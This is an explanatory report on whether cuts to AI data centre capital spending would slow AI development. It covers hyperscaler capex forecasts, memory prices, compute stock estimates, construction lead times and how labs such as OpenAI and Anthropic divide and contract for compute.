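# Would cutting data centre spending slow AI? Capital expenditure, startup valuations and the pace of model development

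## What is being spent on AI data centres, and what would count as a cut?

Large AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, take enormous amounts of computing power to develop and run. Nearly all of that computing power is in data centres, which are warehouse-like buildings full of specialised chips and the cooling, cabling and power supply they need. Companies now spend close to a trillion dollars a year on these buildings and equipment. Accountants count this as capital expenditure, or capex, which is money spent on things that last for years, as opposed to wages or electricity bills. Marcuard Family Office, a wealth manager, cites figures from the investment firm Apollo that put the capex of the biggest US cloud companies at around 2.4% of US GDP in 2026, compared with peaks of 1.2% for the telecoms and fibre build-out in 2000 and 6.6% for the housing boom in 2005.

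This spending affects the pace of AI development in two ways. First, capex pays for chips and the buildings that house them, which gives developers more computing power ("compute") to train larger models and try out more ideas. Second, heavy spending on data centres supports the valuations of AI startups, meaning the prices investors put on whole companies. (OpenAI and Anthropic count as startups here, although Anthropic has been on the stock market since November 2026.) A startup with a high valuation can raise a lot of cash by selling a small stake, then spend it on researchers and more compute. If spending on data centres slowed or fell, AI progress could suffer through either route. How much depends on how strongly each step affects the next, and on what counts as a cut.

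### What the money buys

Most spending on AI data centres goes on computers. Google told investors that servers and networking equipment took about 65% of its spending on technical infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, and data centres the remaining 35%. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) quotes these remarks and reports that Google generally assigns the equipment a useful life of six years, and the buildings between seven and 40. The most expensive part of a data centre therefore also has the shortest useful life. The consultancy Deloitte puts the cost of a typical one-gigawatt site, which draws roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor, at about $38 billion, of which servers make up some 60%.

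The cost of a data centre depends heavily on its chips. Morgan Stanley analysts estimate that a one-gigawatt site costs about $20 billion with Amazon's Trainium3 chips, $27 billion with Google's TPUv7 and $49 billion with Nvidia's Vera Rubin system, as reported by 莊 in *大摩看好AI軍備競賽！五大雲端巨頭2028年資本支出衝1.4兆美元、「這家公司」仍是首選*. Different chips do different amounts of computing per gigawatt, so a cheaper site is not necessarily better value. The same analysts estimate that a data centre can now take up to three years from groundbreaking to opening.

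Frontier labs, the developers of the most capable models, use the resulting computing power for training, experiments and inference. Training is the long computation that produces a model. Before and during training, researchers run many smaller experiments to find out which data, designs and training methods work. Inference is the running of a finished model, mostly to answer customers. It can also require a lot of computing power, and Meta told investors that its Muse models are for now "very compute-intensive to run". Training and experiments together make up a lab's research compute, which most directly affects how fast models improve. Many of the same chips can do all of these jobs, so a lab that runs short can keep its researchers supplied by serving fewer customers, though it would lose revenue.

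### Who spends it

The biggest spenders are the hyperscalers, which are very large cloud companies, chiefly Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet (Google's parent), Meta and Oracle. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI researchers work inside hyperscalers. OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent computing capacity, and the finance professor Jessica Wachter describes the model makers as the hyperscalers' customers in a Barron's article carried by Mint. Newer companies that mainly rent out AI chips, such as CoreWeave, are called neoclouds. They get more attention than their size would suggest. The Swiss bank UBS attributes about 8% of AI capital expenditure to neoclouds, compared with 80% for Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and SpaceX together, according to Asianet Newsable's *UBS Raises AI Spending Forecast To $1.4 Trillion In 2027*.

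TrendForce, a Taiwanese market researcher, publishes one of the broader counts, which adds up the capex of nine cloud providers: Google, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle and the Chinese companies ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu. In October 2026 it forecast that they would spend $957 billion in 2026, 106% more than in 2025, and over $1.5 trillion in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Cloud Providers’ 2027 Capital Spending May Exceed $1.5 Trillion* (2026).

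The companies' own guidance also points to higher spending. For 2026, Amazon plans to spend about $220 billion, Alphabet $195–205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta $135–145 billion. Fitzgerald puts the total at $720–740 billion, of which the four spent over $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier. None has yet given a figure for 2027, but Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more", Alphabet expects a significant increase, and Fitzgerald thinks the four will probably spend a trillion dollars.

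These totals cover everything the companies invest in, including things unrelated to AI. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, accounted for $51.1 billion, or about 65%, of the company's $78.7 billion in the third quarter; the rest went to its other businesses, which include warehouses and delivery fleets. The non-AI spending can't simply be subtracted because companies do not consistently disclose what they spend on AI, according to a Reuters analysis in Khaleej Times, *AI investment boom puts Big Tech's free cash flow under pressure* (2026). UBS estimates that AI spending alone will be about $1 trillion worldwide in 2026. This matches TrendForce's total only by coincidence, since UBS leaves out non-AI spending such as warehouses and includes many smaller spenders. UBS put AI-related spending by the major technology companies at over $600 billion in 2026, according to The Tribune's *Tech giants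 AI spending to exceed USD 1 trillion in 2027*, so AI evidently accounts for most of their investment, but not all of it.

Until recently the hyperscalers could pay for all this out of their own earnings. Capex is usually compared with operating cash flow, the cash a business brings in before it invests. What remains after capex is free cash flow. Oracle's capex rose from 47% of its operating cash flow in fiscal 2022 to 174% in fiscal 2026, Khaleej Times reports. The others are heading in that direction. Analysts expect the five hyperscalers' yearly capex to rise by about $534 billion between 2025 and 2027, but their operating cash flow to rise by only $340 billion. Fitzgerald finds that the free cash flow of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta over the latest twelve months fell to $62 billion, down 70% from a year earlier, and that it was negative in the third quarter for all of them except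 Microsoft.

LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* reports that Bank of America estimates hyperscaler capex will reach as much as $1.163 trillion in 2027, leaving a cash deficit of about $163 billion. An analyst cited in Saxena (2026), *Capex to Consume Nearly All Hyperscaler Operating Cash Flow in 2026*, foresees a gap of $600 billion for the four largest companies through 2028. That analyst assumes only $1.8 trillion of capex over the period, which looks low because this year's guidance plus Fitzgerald's figure of $1 trillion for 2027 would nearly reach that total a year early. Companies in this position have to borrow or sell shares to keep building, so their spending depends on investors' willingness to keep funding them, which it did not in 2024.

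### How much of the growth is higher prices

Much of the extra money buys the same things at higher prices, mainly because of memory chips. In UBS's September forecast, as given in Ekonomim's *UBS*, AI capex rises from $506 billion in 2025 to $998 billion in 2026. Memory spending rises from $71 billion to $367 billion, which accounts for 60% of the total increase, while spending on everything else grows by 45%. For 2027, the bank expects memory spending to reach $923 billion and spending on everything else to fall from $631 billion to $525 billion.

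TrendForce's estimates are even more extreme, with memory taking 47% of the big cloud providers' capex in 2026 and 68% in 2027, according to Evertiq's *Memory to account for 68% of cloud giant CapEx by 2027* (2026). Given the growth in total capex that TrendForce assumed at the time, these shares would also imply a drop in spending on everything but memory, of about 9%. That drop is hard to reconcile with TrendForce's forecast that shipments of AI servers will grow by almost 36% in 2027. Other estimates are lower. The research firm SemiAnalysis puts memory at 30% of hyperscaler spending in 2026, up from about 8% in 2023 and 2024, according to Tom's Hardware, and Morgan Stanley puts it at about a quarter of the cost of a Vera Rubin rack. The 68% is probably too high, but even the low estimates show a steep rise.

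Higher prices also account for part of the growth in server sales. TrendForce expects revenue from AI servers to grow by more than 90% in 2027, from $479 billion to nearly $920 billion. With 36% more servers, that is roughly 40% more revenue per server. Some of this is real improvement, since the newer racks do more computing. But when TrendForce raised its forecast for capex growth in 2027 from 50% to 60%, it cited more expensive servers and components, and suppliers who want payment in advance. Morgan Stanley raised its own forecasts for 2027 and 2028 by 9% and 10% in July. The immediate trigger was a rise of about 20% in the cost of systems built on graphics processors (GPUs), the most common type of AI chip. Neither forecaster needed to assume that companies would buy more machines than previously expected.

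Capex is therefore currently a poor measure of how much compute is being added. If memory prices collapsed, capex could fall while the companies installed as many chips as before, and if prices kept rising, a flat budget would buy fewer chips.

### What forecasters expect, and how often they have been wrong

Estimates of 2027 spending range from about $1 trillion to $1.75 trillion. The low figure is from the consultancy Capital Economics, cited in CBS News' *Data centers are unpopular — and a powerful motor of economic growth*. The high figure is from UBS's chief economist, Arend Kapteyn, cited in 东方财富网's *瑞银：AI基建撑起全球增长半边天 云厂商明年资本开支达1.75万亿美元* (2026). Differing definitions explain part of the gap. For instance, some lists of the five largest spenders include Oracle, while others include SpaceX instead. But definitions cannot explain all of it, because Kapteyn's $1.75 trillion covers only hyperscalers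 and still exceeds the $1.4 trillion that other UBS analysts expect for AI capex worldwide.

Most forecasters expect a marked slowdown in 2028. Morgan Stanley forecasts that capex by hyperscalers and neoclouds will grow by 93% in 2026, 61% in 2027 and 14% in 2028, according to The Tribune's *AI spending growth seen slowing sharply by 2028, marking shift towards software*. UBS expects worldwide spending to rise only from $1.4 trillion to $1.5 trillion in 2028. In July the bank had been more pessimistic about Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta, forecasting growth of 76%, 25% and then 6%, as 聯合新聞網's *雲端巨擘資本支出估降溫* reports.

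None of these forecasts is a cut in the ordinary sense. Morgan Stanley's three growth rates, compounded, put spending in 2028 at about three and a half times its 2025 level. Even UBS's July figures imply more than a doubling. TrendForce also forecast in August that growth would slow in 2027, but added that this "does not suggest a decline in AI investments" (Evertiq, *AI server shipments forecast raised to 31% YoY in 2026*, 2026).

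"Reduced capex" often refers to a delay or a lower forecast rather than a cut in current spending. In October, Microsoft lowered its 2026 guidance by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity. *Smaller AI Spending Forecasts, Sold-Out Computing Power* (Thoelcke, 2026) quotes the investor Stephanie Link, who suggested in November that data centre spending up to 2030 might come to $3–4 trillion instead of the $7 trillion once projected. Spread evenly over four years, the lower forecast is still $750 billion to $1 trillion a year, close to what companies spend now.

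Capital Economics is an exception. Its economist Stephen Brown told CBS News that AI companies would need about $2 trillion in revenue by the early 2030s to justify current investment, which he thinks is very unlikely. The firm expects investment to ease, though not to zero.

Forecasts of a slowdown deserve some suspicion, because analysts have kept guessing too low. TrendForce's first figure for 2026, in *CSP CapEx to Soar Past US$520 Billion in 2026* (2025), was little more than half of its latest one, and the later addition of ByteDance to the list explains only part of the difference. In November 2025, UBS's *Can AI power the market even higher?* forecast that worldwide AI capex would reach $1.3 trillion in 2030; the bank now expects it to pass that sum in 2027. A Barron's analysis carried by Mint found that analysts had raised their consensus forecast for the five hyperscalers' fiscal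 2027 capex by 183% on average since their first estimates, compared with a usual revision of 33% over the past decade. UBS's July forecast was that the four largest companies would spend $673 billion in 2026, but their guidance is now at least $720 billion. These underestimates do not show that the next forecast is also too low, and some of them came from memory prices that few people foresaw.

### Four cases

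"A cut" can mean anything from slower growth in spending to a halt to construction, so this section uses four cases. The amounts below are yearly capex for TrendForce's nine companies. They are at 2026 hardware prices, except in the first row, where TrendForce's forecast already includes higher prices.

| Case | Yearly capex from 2027 | What it amounts to |
|---|---|---|
| Spending keeps growing | Over $1.5 trillion in 2027 | TrendForce's current forecast |
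| Spending stays flat | About $957 billion | The level of 2026, roughly double that of 2025 |
| Spending halves | About $480 billion | Slightly more than in 2025 |
| Spending stops | Close to zero | No new sites or chip orders; existing data centres keep running |

Slower growth, which most forecasters expect for 2028, falls between the first case and the second. Halving spending would be drastic for chipmakers and builders, but it would only return spending to about its 2025 level, which was a record at the time. Companies would still be adding new chips to those already in place.

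A complete stop to spending is an extreme case, useful for working out what the existing machines could do by themselves. Contracts alone make a quick stop unlikely. Google had $924 billion of future purchase commitments at the end of September 2026. UBS considers delays to particular projects, lower prices and mergers among neoclouds more likely than a broad collapse. The bank would change its mind if the AI labs' revenue growth slowed markedly, if customers left more cloud capacity idle, or if better algorithms sharply reduced the compute that models need.

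## How quickly would a spending cut reduce computing power?

A spending cut shrinks the amount of AI computing power added each year, but the total falls only if old chips leave service faster than new ones arrive. This is because capital expenditure is a flow, measured in dollars per year, while computing power is a stock made up of all the chips in service, including those that companies bought years ago.

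As a formula:

next year's stock = this year's stock − retired chips + (spending × compute per dollar)

Compute per dollar usually rises, because each new generation of chips does more work for the money. A company with a constant budget therefore adds more compute each year than it did the year before.

### How big the stock is

The best public estimates of AI chip sales come from Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that draws on company accounts, official statements and analysts' reports. It counts chips in H100-equivalents, dividing each chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by that of Nvidia's H100, the most common AI chip of 2023 and 2024. One of Google's TPUv7 chips counts as about 2.3. For most of the estimates in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, the top of the error range is about twice the bottom, so precise figures mean little here.

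Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The quarterly figures in its *AI chip production* add up to about 0.3 million for 2022, 1.3 million for 2023 and 5.3 million for 2024. That leaves roughly 13 million for 2025, so about two-thirds of the stock was less than a year old.

### A worked example

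In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that hyperscaler capex was growing by about 70% a year and compute per dollar by about 30%. If both trends continued, companies would add 13 × 1.7 × 1.3 ≈ 29 million H100-equivalents in the following year, bringing the stock to 49 million. They would add 13 × 1.3 ≈ 17 million if spending stayed flat, and about 8.5 million if it halved.

| Yearly spending | Stock after one year | Stock after two years |
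|---|---|---|
| Grows by 70% a year | 49 million (2.4 times the start) | 112 million (5.6 times) |
| Stays flat | 37 million (1.85 times) | 59 million (2.9 times) |
| Halves, then stays there | 28 million (1.4 times) | 39 million (2.0 times) |

The table starts from 20 million and ignores retirements. Even in the bottom row, the stock doubles in two years. But a spending cut leaves the world with less compute than it would otherwise have had, and the gap widens over time. If spending is halved, the world has 58% of that compute after one year and 35% after two.

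If spending stays flat, the world's stock of computing power grows more slowly each year. It grows by 85% in the first year, 60% in the second and 48% in the third, and the rate then falls gradually towards 30%, the yearly improvement in compute per dollar. *Slowdown After 2028*, an essay from 2025, expects a more sudden slowdown in the computing power of the largest training systems, from growth of 3.55 times a year to 1.4 times once funding stops rising. The two results are compatible because the essay compares each new training system with the one before, and a developer has to pay for each system afresh. The world's stock also includes computing power from earlier years, which makes its growth slow more gradually for a while.

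Chip retirements change little at first. If 10% of the stock were retired every year, each first-year multiple in the table would fall by 0.1, so halving spending would give 1.3 instead of 1.4. The 10% is an assumption, and is probably too high for now. Epoch AI says only that AI hardware generally lasts several years, that the exact figure is controversial, and that many chips sold in 2023 or earlier are probably still running. Those chips are a tiny part of the total anyway.

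### The same example with newer figures

Epoch AI's more recent figures, in *Trends in AI* (2026, updated in November), show the compute that chipmakers sell each quarter growing by a factor of 2.5 a year and chip performance per dollar improving by 49% a year. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) reports that the total sold to date grew by a factor of 2.6 between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026. At that rate, the roughly 12.6 million sold by mid-2025 would have grown to about 33 million by mid-2026.

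If full-year sales in 2026 are 2.5 times those of 2025, the total will reach about 52 million by the end of the year. The next table starts from that total.

| Yearly spending from 2027 | Stock at the end of 2027 | Stock at the end of 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Grows enough to keep additions rising 2.5 times a year | 134 million | 337 million |
| Stays flat at the 2026 level | 101 million | 173 million |
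| Halves, then stays there | 77 million | 113 million |

The growth multiples are almost the same as in the older example because the newest chips again make up more than 60% of the stock. On the table's figures, two years of flat spending would leave the stock about nine months behind the trend at the end of 2028, and two years of halved spending would leave it about 14 months behind.

Epoch AI sees some evidence that growth in computing power has slowed since 2024, but the slowdown is not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before sales of Nvidia's new Rubin chips. Its *Data Insights* reports that shipments of Google's TPUs, measured in computing power, doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026.

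The 49% improvement is a less certain input. Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar* gives a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. Performance per dollar rose 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The data stop at the end of 2025, and they cover the price of chips but not of servers, buildings or power supply. If the near-doubling of AI capex that UBS expects for 2026 buys 2.5 times as much compute as in 2025, compute per dollar of total spending is rising by about 27%, close to Epoch's older figure. With a 30% improvement, flat spending in 2027 would multiply the stock by 1.8 and halved spending by 1.4. If higher memory prices cancelled out the improvement, the multiples would be 1.6 and 1.3.

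A spending cut could also lower chip prices, which would reduce its effect on computing power. Advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory limited AI chip production in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. When factories are selling all they can make, a fall in demand is partly absorbed by lower prices. One commenter on *Slowdown After 2028* estimated that data centres with Nvidia chips would cost 30–60% less if most of Nvidia's profit margin disappeared. Half the money would then buy about 70% as many chips at the low end of that range, and more chips than before at the high end. Nvidia would not give up its whole margin the moment orders fell, but halving spending would probably cut new computing power by less than half.

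Measuring capacity in H100-equivalents also understates how much more work the newest chips can do for customers. In the same comparison of mid-2025 with mid-2026, capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6 times, against 2.6 times for peak operations. Running agents depends heavily on memory and on the speed of the links between chips, where Blackwell improved most. By Epoch's model, Nvidia's GB300 has eight times the capacity per chip of its H200, and Rubin will have only about 2.2 times that of the GB300. These figures are calculated, and in a check on one AI model, Kimi K3, the GB300 delivered about half the predicted capacity.

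### If spending stopped altogether

If companies bought no more chips after the end of 2026, they would still have the 52 million H100-equivalents, and the compute in use would rise for some months because chips take time to get from the factory to a working data centre. At the end of 2025, for example, chipmakers had sold 20 million H100-equivalents, but Epoch AI estimates that only 12–16 million were running, depending on whether the lag was two quarters or one. If sales had stopped then, running compute would still have grown by 25–67% as companies installed the remaining chips.

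After that, the remaining computing power depends on how long chips last. If every chip went out of service four years after the year of its sale, about 46 million H100-equivalents would remain at the end of 2028, 32 million at the end of 2029 and none at the end of 2030. With a six-year life, the period over which Google writes off its servers, each of those dates would be two years later. The decline starts slowly and then becomes very steep because so much of the stock is new.

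In practice, chips would not all leave service on schedule. Operators often retire a working chip because a newer one does more computing with the same electricity. By the specifications in Epoch AI's data, Nvidia's B300 does about 2.3 times as much computing per watt as its A100 from 2020. Companies with no newer chips to install would have good reason to keep their old ones running.

If 10% of the world's AI compute were retired in 2027, replacing it would take only 11–16% of 2026 spending, depending on how much compute per dollar improved. Spending would therefore have to fall by about 85% before the total began to shrink. Replacement would cost more around 2030, when the large 2026 purchases start to age.

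### How long a cut takes to have an effect

The examples treat a year's spending as if it turned into compute in the same year. In practice the delay depends on what the money buys. Epoch AI estimated the main lead times in 2025, along with the size of investment at which each one starts to hold a developer back:

| What an expansion requires | Developer's investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
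| Renting chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About half a year |
| Building a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Building a very large data centre or a power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrading a chip factory | $30 billion | About 2 years |
| Building a new leading-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Spending cuts take effect after the same delays. A company that cancels chip orders could have less compute than planned within a year. Installation adds little delay. The neocloud CoreWeave took about three months to get delivered hardware working in early 2025, and only weeks by the end of that year.

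A company that stopped breaking ground on new data centres would see the effect on its computing power much later. Epoch AI now estimates that a gigawatt-scale site takes about 2.1 years to build, and GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) gives a range from just over a year to about 3.6 years for the sites that Epoch tracks. Most of the large sites due to open in 2027 and 2028 are therefore already under construction, so a freeze on new sites from January 2027 would mainly reduce capacity from 2029 onwards.

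A spending cut would take even longer to affect the supply of power and chips. Large US power plants have historically taken two to six years to build. An existing chip factory can expand in about two years, including a 12–18 month wait for equipment, mostly from the Dutch company ASML. If chipmakers cancelled new factories in 2027, they would make fewer chips in the early 2030s than they otherwise would have.

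### Would growth slow down even without a cut?

Epoch AI used these lead times to argue in 2025 that compute growth would soon slow by itself. Its best guess was that each tenfold increase in a developer's compute adds about a year to the time between planning a project and putting it to use.

Because nobody knows what a thousandfold increase in compute would earn, the argument goes, investors prefer to pay for a smaller step, perhaps tenfold, and look at the returns before paying for the next. At small scales a developer can rent more chips and see the returns quickly, but larger steps require waiting for new buildings, then for power plants and eventually for chip factories. Each round of spending and learning takes longer than the last, so spending grows more slowly even if every round pays off. OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of compute at the time, and that stock was growing 2.2 times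 a year. At that pace, it would reach $1 trillion around 2030. With the longer lead times, Epoch expected it to do so around 2035.

Epoch was fairly confident of the direction but not of the size. It thought the true increase might be only four months per tenfold step "instead of 8 months", though its best guess was a year. It also listed ways the argument could fail. Investors might learn to judge returns before a system is in use, for instance from better benchmarks. Companies can apply for permits before they have the funding, and a government could pay to speed things up. xAI built its first Colossus data centre, with over 100,000 H100s, in 122 days. However, Epoch left out some possible bottlenecks that could make the increase larger, such as the time it takes to train enough construction workers.

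So far, growth has not slowed as the forecast suggested. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI's power capacity tripled in 2025 and its computing power roughly quadrupled. The company committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as the year before. The 2025 analysis dated Hyperion, Meta's data centre in Louisiana, to late 2029 or 2030. Epoch AI now expects the site to have 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028, more than twice as many as the largest data centre today. Investors have evidently been willing to fund more computing power before seeing the returns on their earlier spending.

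Two years of fast growth are not enough to show whether Epoch is right, because the longest delays in the table, those for new chip factories, apply at scales that developers are only now approaching. If Epoch proves right later in the decade, the top row of the second table is too optimistic. A spending cut would then reduce compute by less than the table implies, because some of the growth would not have happened even without the cut.

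### Why building would continue after a cut

Satariano, Mozur and colleagues reported in *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence* that hundreds of major data centres were under construction in August 2026. A company that cuts its budget has strong reasons to finish the ones it has started. Deloitte's typical one-gigawatt site costs $38 billion, including about $23 billion for servers. Once the company has spent the other $15 billion on the building, cooling and power supply, finishing the site costs only another $23 billion. That may well be worth spending, even if the project looked too expensive at $38 billion.

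Contracts such as Google's purchase commitments would also delay a fall in computing power, as would the commitments of labs that rent compute. OpenAI reportedly rents mostly on long-term contracts, which keep the same chips in its fleet for several years, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*.

This protection is limited because companies build the largest sites in phases, with several buildings on one campus, and can drop the later phases at little cost. They also install servers last. Since servers are the biggest expense, a company that is very short of cash could finish a building and leave it partly empty. That would save money quickly and reduce computing power much sooner than the two-year construction time suggests. Whether companies could do this depends on how far ahead they have committed to buying chips.

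### Chips without power

A chip adds no usable computing power until it has a building and electricity. The Week's *Data centers* (2026), a digest of press commentary from October, describes billion-dollar projects held up by a lack of workers, gas turbines, grid connections and permits. It cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that only 50% of planned data centre capacity may be built in the near term. In the same digest, the Bloomberg columnist Chris Bryant warns that AI companies may end up with chips but no working data centre to put them in. First-time developers are responsible for nearly half of the planned US capacity and may not deliver what they have promised.

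Where power is the bottleneck, a company could buy fewer chips without losing any running compute for some time, because it would only be reducing its stock of idle chips. Cutting spending on substations, turbines or buildings would do more damage, because chips the company had already bought would sit unused. Where there is spare power, cutting chip orders would do more damage than cutting infrastructure, and would reduce compute within months.

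It is hard to tell whether chips or powered buildings are more often in short supply. The price of renting a GPU for an hour rose by about 30% in the early months of 2026, according to Epoch AI, so customers wanted more compute than was running. But either shortage would raise that price. The Wall Street Journal's Asa Fitch finds it curious that chipmakers have not warned about construction delays, and suggests that they may not know how much capacity is being built or how much is idle.

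## Which AI developers would lose computing power?

The leading labs use only part of the world's AI computing power, so a smaller world supply would not necessarily leave them with less. OpenAI or Anthropic could keep growing for a while by taking a larger share, leaving less for everyone else who runs AI. A lab that failed to get a larger share could protect its research by serving fewer customers. Both options are limited, and more so for labs that rent their chips than for labs whose parent companies own the chips.

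### How much the leading labs use

In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used 10–15% of the AI compute in operation at the end of 2025, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20–30%. Google and Meta owned about a third of the world total, but Epoch guessed that their frontier labs, Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs, used only about half of that. The five best-supplied developers therefore probably had less than half of the world's AI compute. The rest went to smaller developers, open-weight models (which anyone can download and run), image and video generation, and recommender systems, which choose the posts and adverts people see online.

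Epoch AI refined these estimates in September:

| Lab | H100-equivalents used, December 2025 | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.7 million | 1.3–2.2 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.6 million | 1.0–2.5 million |
| Anthropic | 1.2 million | 0.8–1.7 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.0 million | 0.6–1.6 million |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.6 million | 0.55–0.7 million |

The central estimates add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, or 38–51% of the 12–16 million then running, so "less than half" is likely but not certain.

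OpenAI's figure is the most reliable. The company disclosed that its data centres had 1.9 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converts this into 1.7 million chips, using the power each type of Nvidia chip needs and assuming that OpenAI's mix of chips matched Nvidia's sales. The power for each chip includes its share of the server and other equipment, and comes to about 1,450 watts for an H100. As a check, Epoch AI also converted OpenAI's reported $16.3 billion cloud bill for 2025 into chips at market rental prices, and got 1.6 million.

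Anthropic's figure depends mainly on a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic's capacity was 1.4 gigawatts, about three-quarters of its own. Yet Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud computing that year. Cheaper chips or rapid growth late in the year could explain the difference, but OpenAI's estimate of its rival could also be wrong. For Google and Meta, Epoch has to guess how the parent companies divide their chips between frontier AI and everything else.

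### Taking a larger share

OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, while the world's total tripled in 2025. Epoch AI imagines two labs that together start with 20% of the world's computing power and quadruple theirs every year while the world total triples. Their share would grow by a third each year, reaching 27% after one year, 36% after two, 47% after three and more than 80% after five.

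If spending fell, Epoch's two labs would reach the limit of the computing power available to them sooner. The table below uses the previous section's estimate of the world stock, 52 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026. The labs start with 20% of it, or 10.4 million, and need 31 million more to quadruple their compute in 2027.

| Yearly spending from 2027 | Share of 2027's new chips the two labs need | Share of world stock, end of 2027 | Share of world stock, end of 2028 |
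|---|---|---|---|
| Grows enough to keep additions rising 2.5 times a year | 38% | 31% | 49% |
| Stays flat | 64% | 41% | 96% |
| Halves, then stays there | 125% | 54% | 147% |

Figures above 100% are impossible, so with halved spending the labs could not quadruple their compute even in the first year, unless they took over chips that others already use. With flat spending they might quadruple it once, but would be very unlikely to do so twice. The real labs probably have less room to grow than this, because OpenAI and Anthropic were on course to increase their compute faster than the world total again in 2026, and so to start 2027 with a larger share of it.

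The two labs could still do much better than the average user. If they obtained half of all new chips in 2027, their compute would grow 3.4 times with flat spending and 2.2 times with halved spending, compared with 1.6 times and 1.3 times for everyone else. Much of the shortage in the first year or two would therefore fall on smaller developers and on companies that rent chips for other purposes.

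Chips already in use are harder to get because long-term cloud contracts cover many of them, but one frontier developer has given up compute to another. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, xAI's data centre in Memphis, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of the neighbouring Colossus 2. The price was $1.25 billion a month, according to a passage from the prospectus of SpaceX, xAI's owner, that the programmer Simon Willison (2026) quoted.

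Whether the labs could outbid other users depends on why spending fell. If lenders became wary of data centres, or local authorities stopped approving them, the labs' customers would still want as much AI as before, and the labs could afford to pay more for existing chips. If spending fell because AI was earning less than investors had hoped, the labs would be short of money when they needed to outbid others.

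Once the labs use most of the world's AI compute, their compute can no longer grow much faster than the total. A 10% smaller world supply would then mean roughly 10% less for the labs, so the same cut would hurt them more in 2030 than in 2027. Epoch calculates that quadrupling the labs' compute every year would at that stage require capex to more than double every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. It thinks this would be feasible only if AI began to speed up economic growth dramatically.

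### Moving compute from customers to research

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed in October before selling shares to the public, gives the most detailed public account of how a lab divides its compute. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, including $2.38 billion (27%) on serving paying customers. Tom's Hardware estimates in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) that free access to Claude cost at most $640 million. That leaves at least $5.93 billion (66%) for training, research and the company's own use of Claude.

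Anthropic therefore has little serving capacity that it could move to research. Ending free access would raise its research compute by 11% at most. Halving the service to paying customers would raise it by 20%, but could cost about half the company's revenue, which was $16.3 billion in those six months.

If Anthropic lost a fifth of its compute and wanted to keep its research intact, it would have to end free access and cut paid service by about half. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI divided its 2025 compute about evenly between research and inference, so it could absorb the same proportional loss with a smaller cut to inference, of 40%.

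These calculations assume that all paid use earns the same revenue per unit of compute. In practice, a lab would raise prices or drop its least profitable customers first, so its revenue would fall by a smaller proportion than its compute. Anthropic is well placed to do this. It told investors that it has "consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment", with more demand than it can meet. It has evidently chosen to keep some customers waiting while it uses about two-thirds of its compute for research and internal work. A lab that does this when money is plentiful would probably protect its research in a shortage too.

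But a developer that turns customers away may lose them permanently. Many of Anthropic's customers have no long-term contract and can leave at any time, and five of them provide about a quarter of its revenue, according to Muppidi and Hirsch, in *7 figures to figure out Anthropic’s business*. Some of the compute used to serve customers is also hard to move to research, because a developer may not control the chips that its cloud partners use to run its models, as Epoch AI points out. Hindustan Times' *Don’t expect supersize profits from Anthropic any time soon* (2026) reports that almost half of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of the year came through the cloud businesses of Google, Amazon and Microsoft.

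Anthropic could pay for research for some time without this year's revenue. At the end of June it had about $132 billion in cash and readily available investments, enough for more than three years of compute at the third quarter's rate of $9.9 billion a quarter. However, its bills are about to rise steeply because of contracts it has already signed.

### What the contracts guarantee

In early November Anthropic disclosed that it had committed to buy or lease $895.4 billion of computing capacity and infrastructure, half of it before December 2030, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026). A week later the total was $900.9 billion, with some payments running to 2045. OpenAI has about $750 billion in commitments. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that $70.7 billion of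 Anthropic's total falls due in the year to September 2027. That is slightly more than a year of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate.

The contracts differ in how easily Anthropic could get out of them. These are the largest of those for which Tom's Hardware lists the terms:

| Supplier | Amount | Runs until | Can Anthropic leave early? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom, for Google-designed chips | About $161 billion | Five years for each lease | Only after a default |
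| SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5 billion | 2029 | Yes, with 90 days' notice from early 2027 |
| Google | At least $114.5 billion | 2033 | Only if Google breaks the contract |
| Amazon | At least $110 billion | 2036 | Only if Amazon breaks the contract |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | 2033 | Only if Microsoft breaks the contract or fails to deliver |
| Nscale, a neocloud | Up to $44.6 billion | 2033 | Only in limited cases, such as late delivery |
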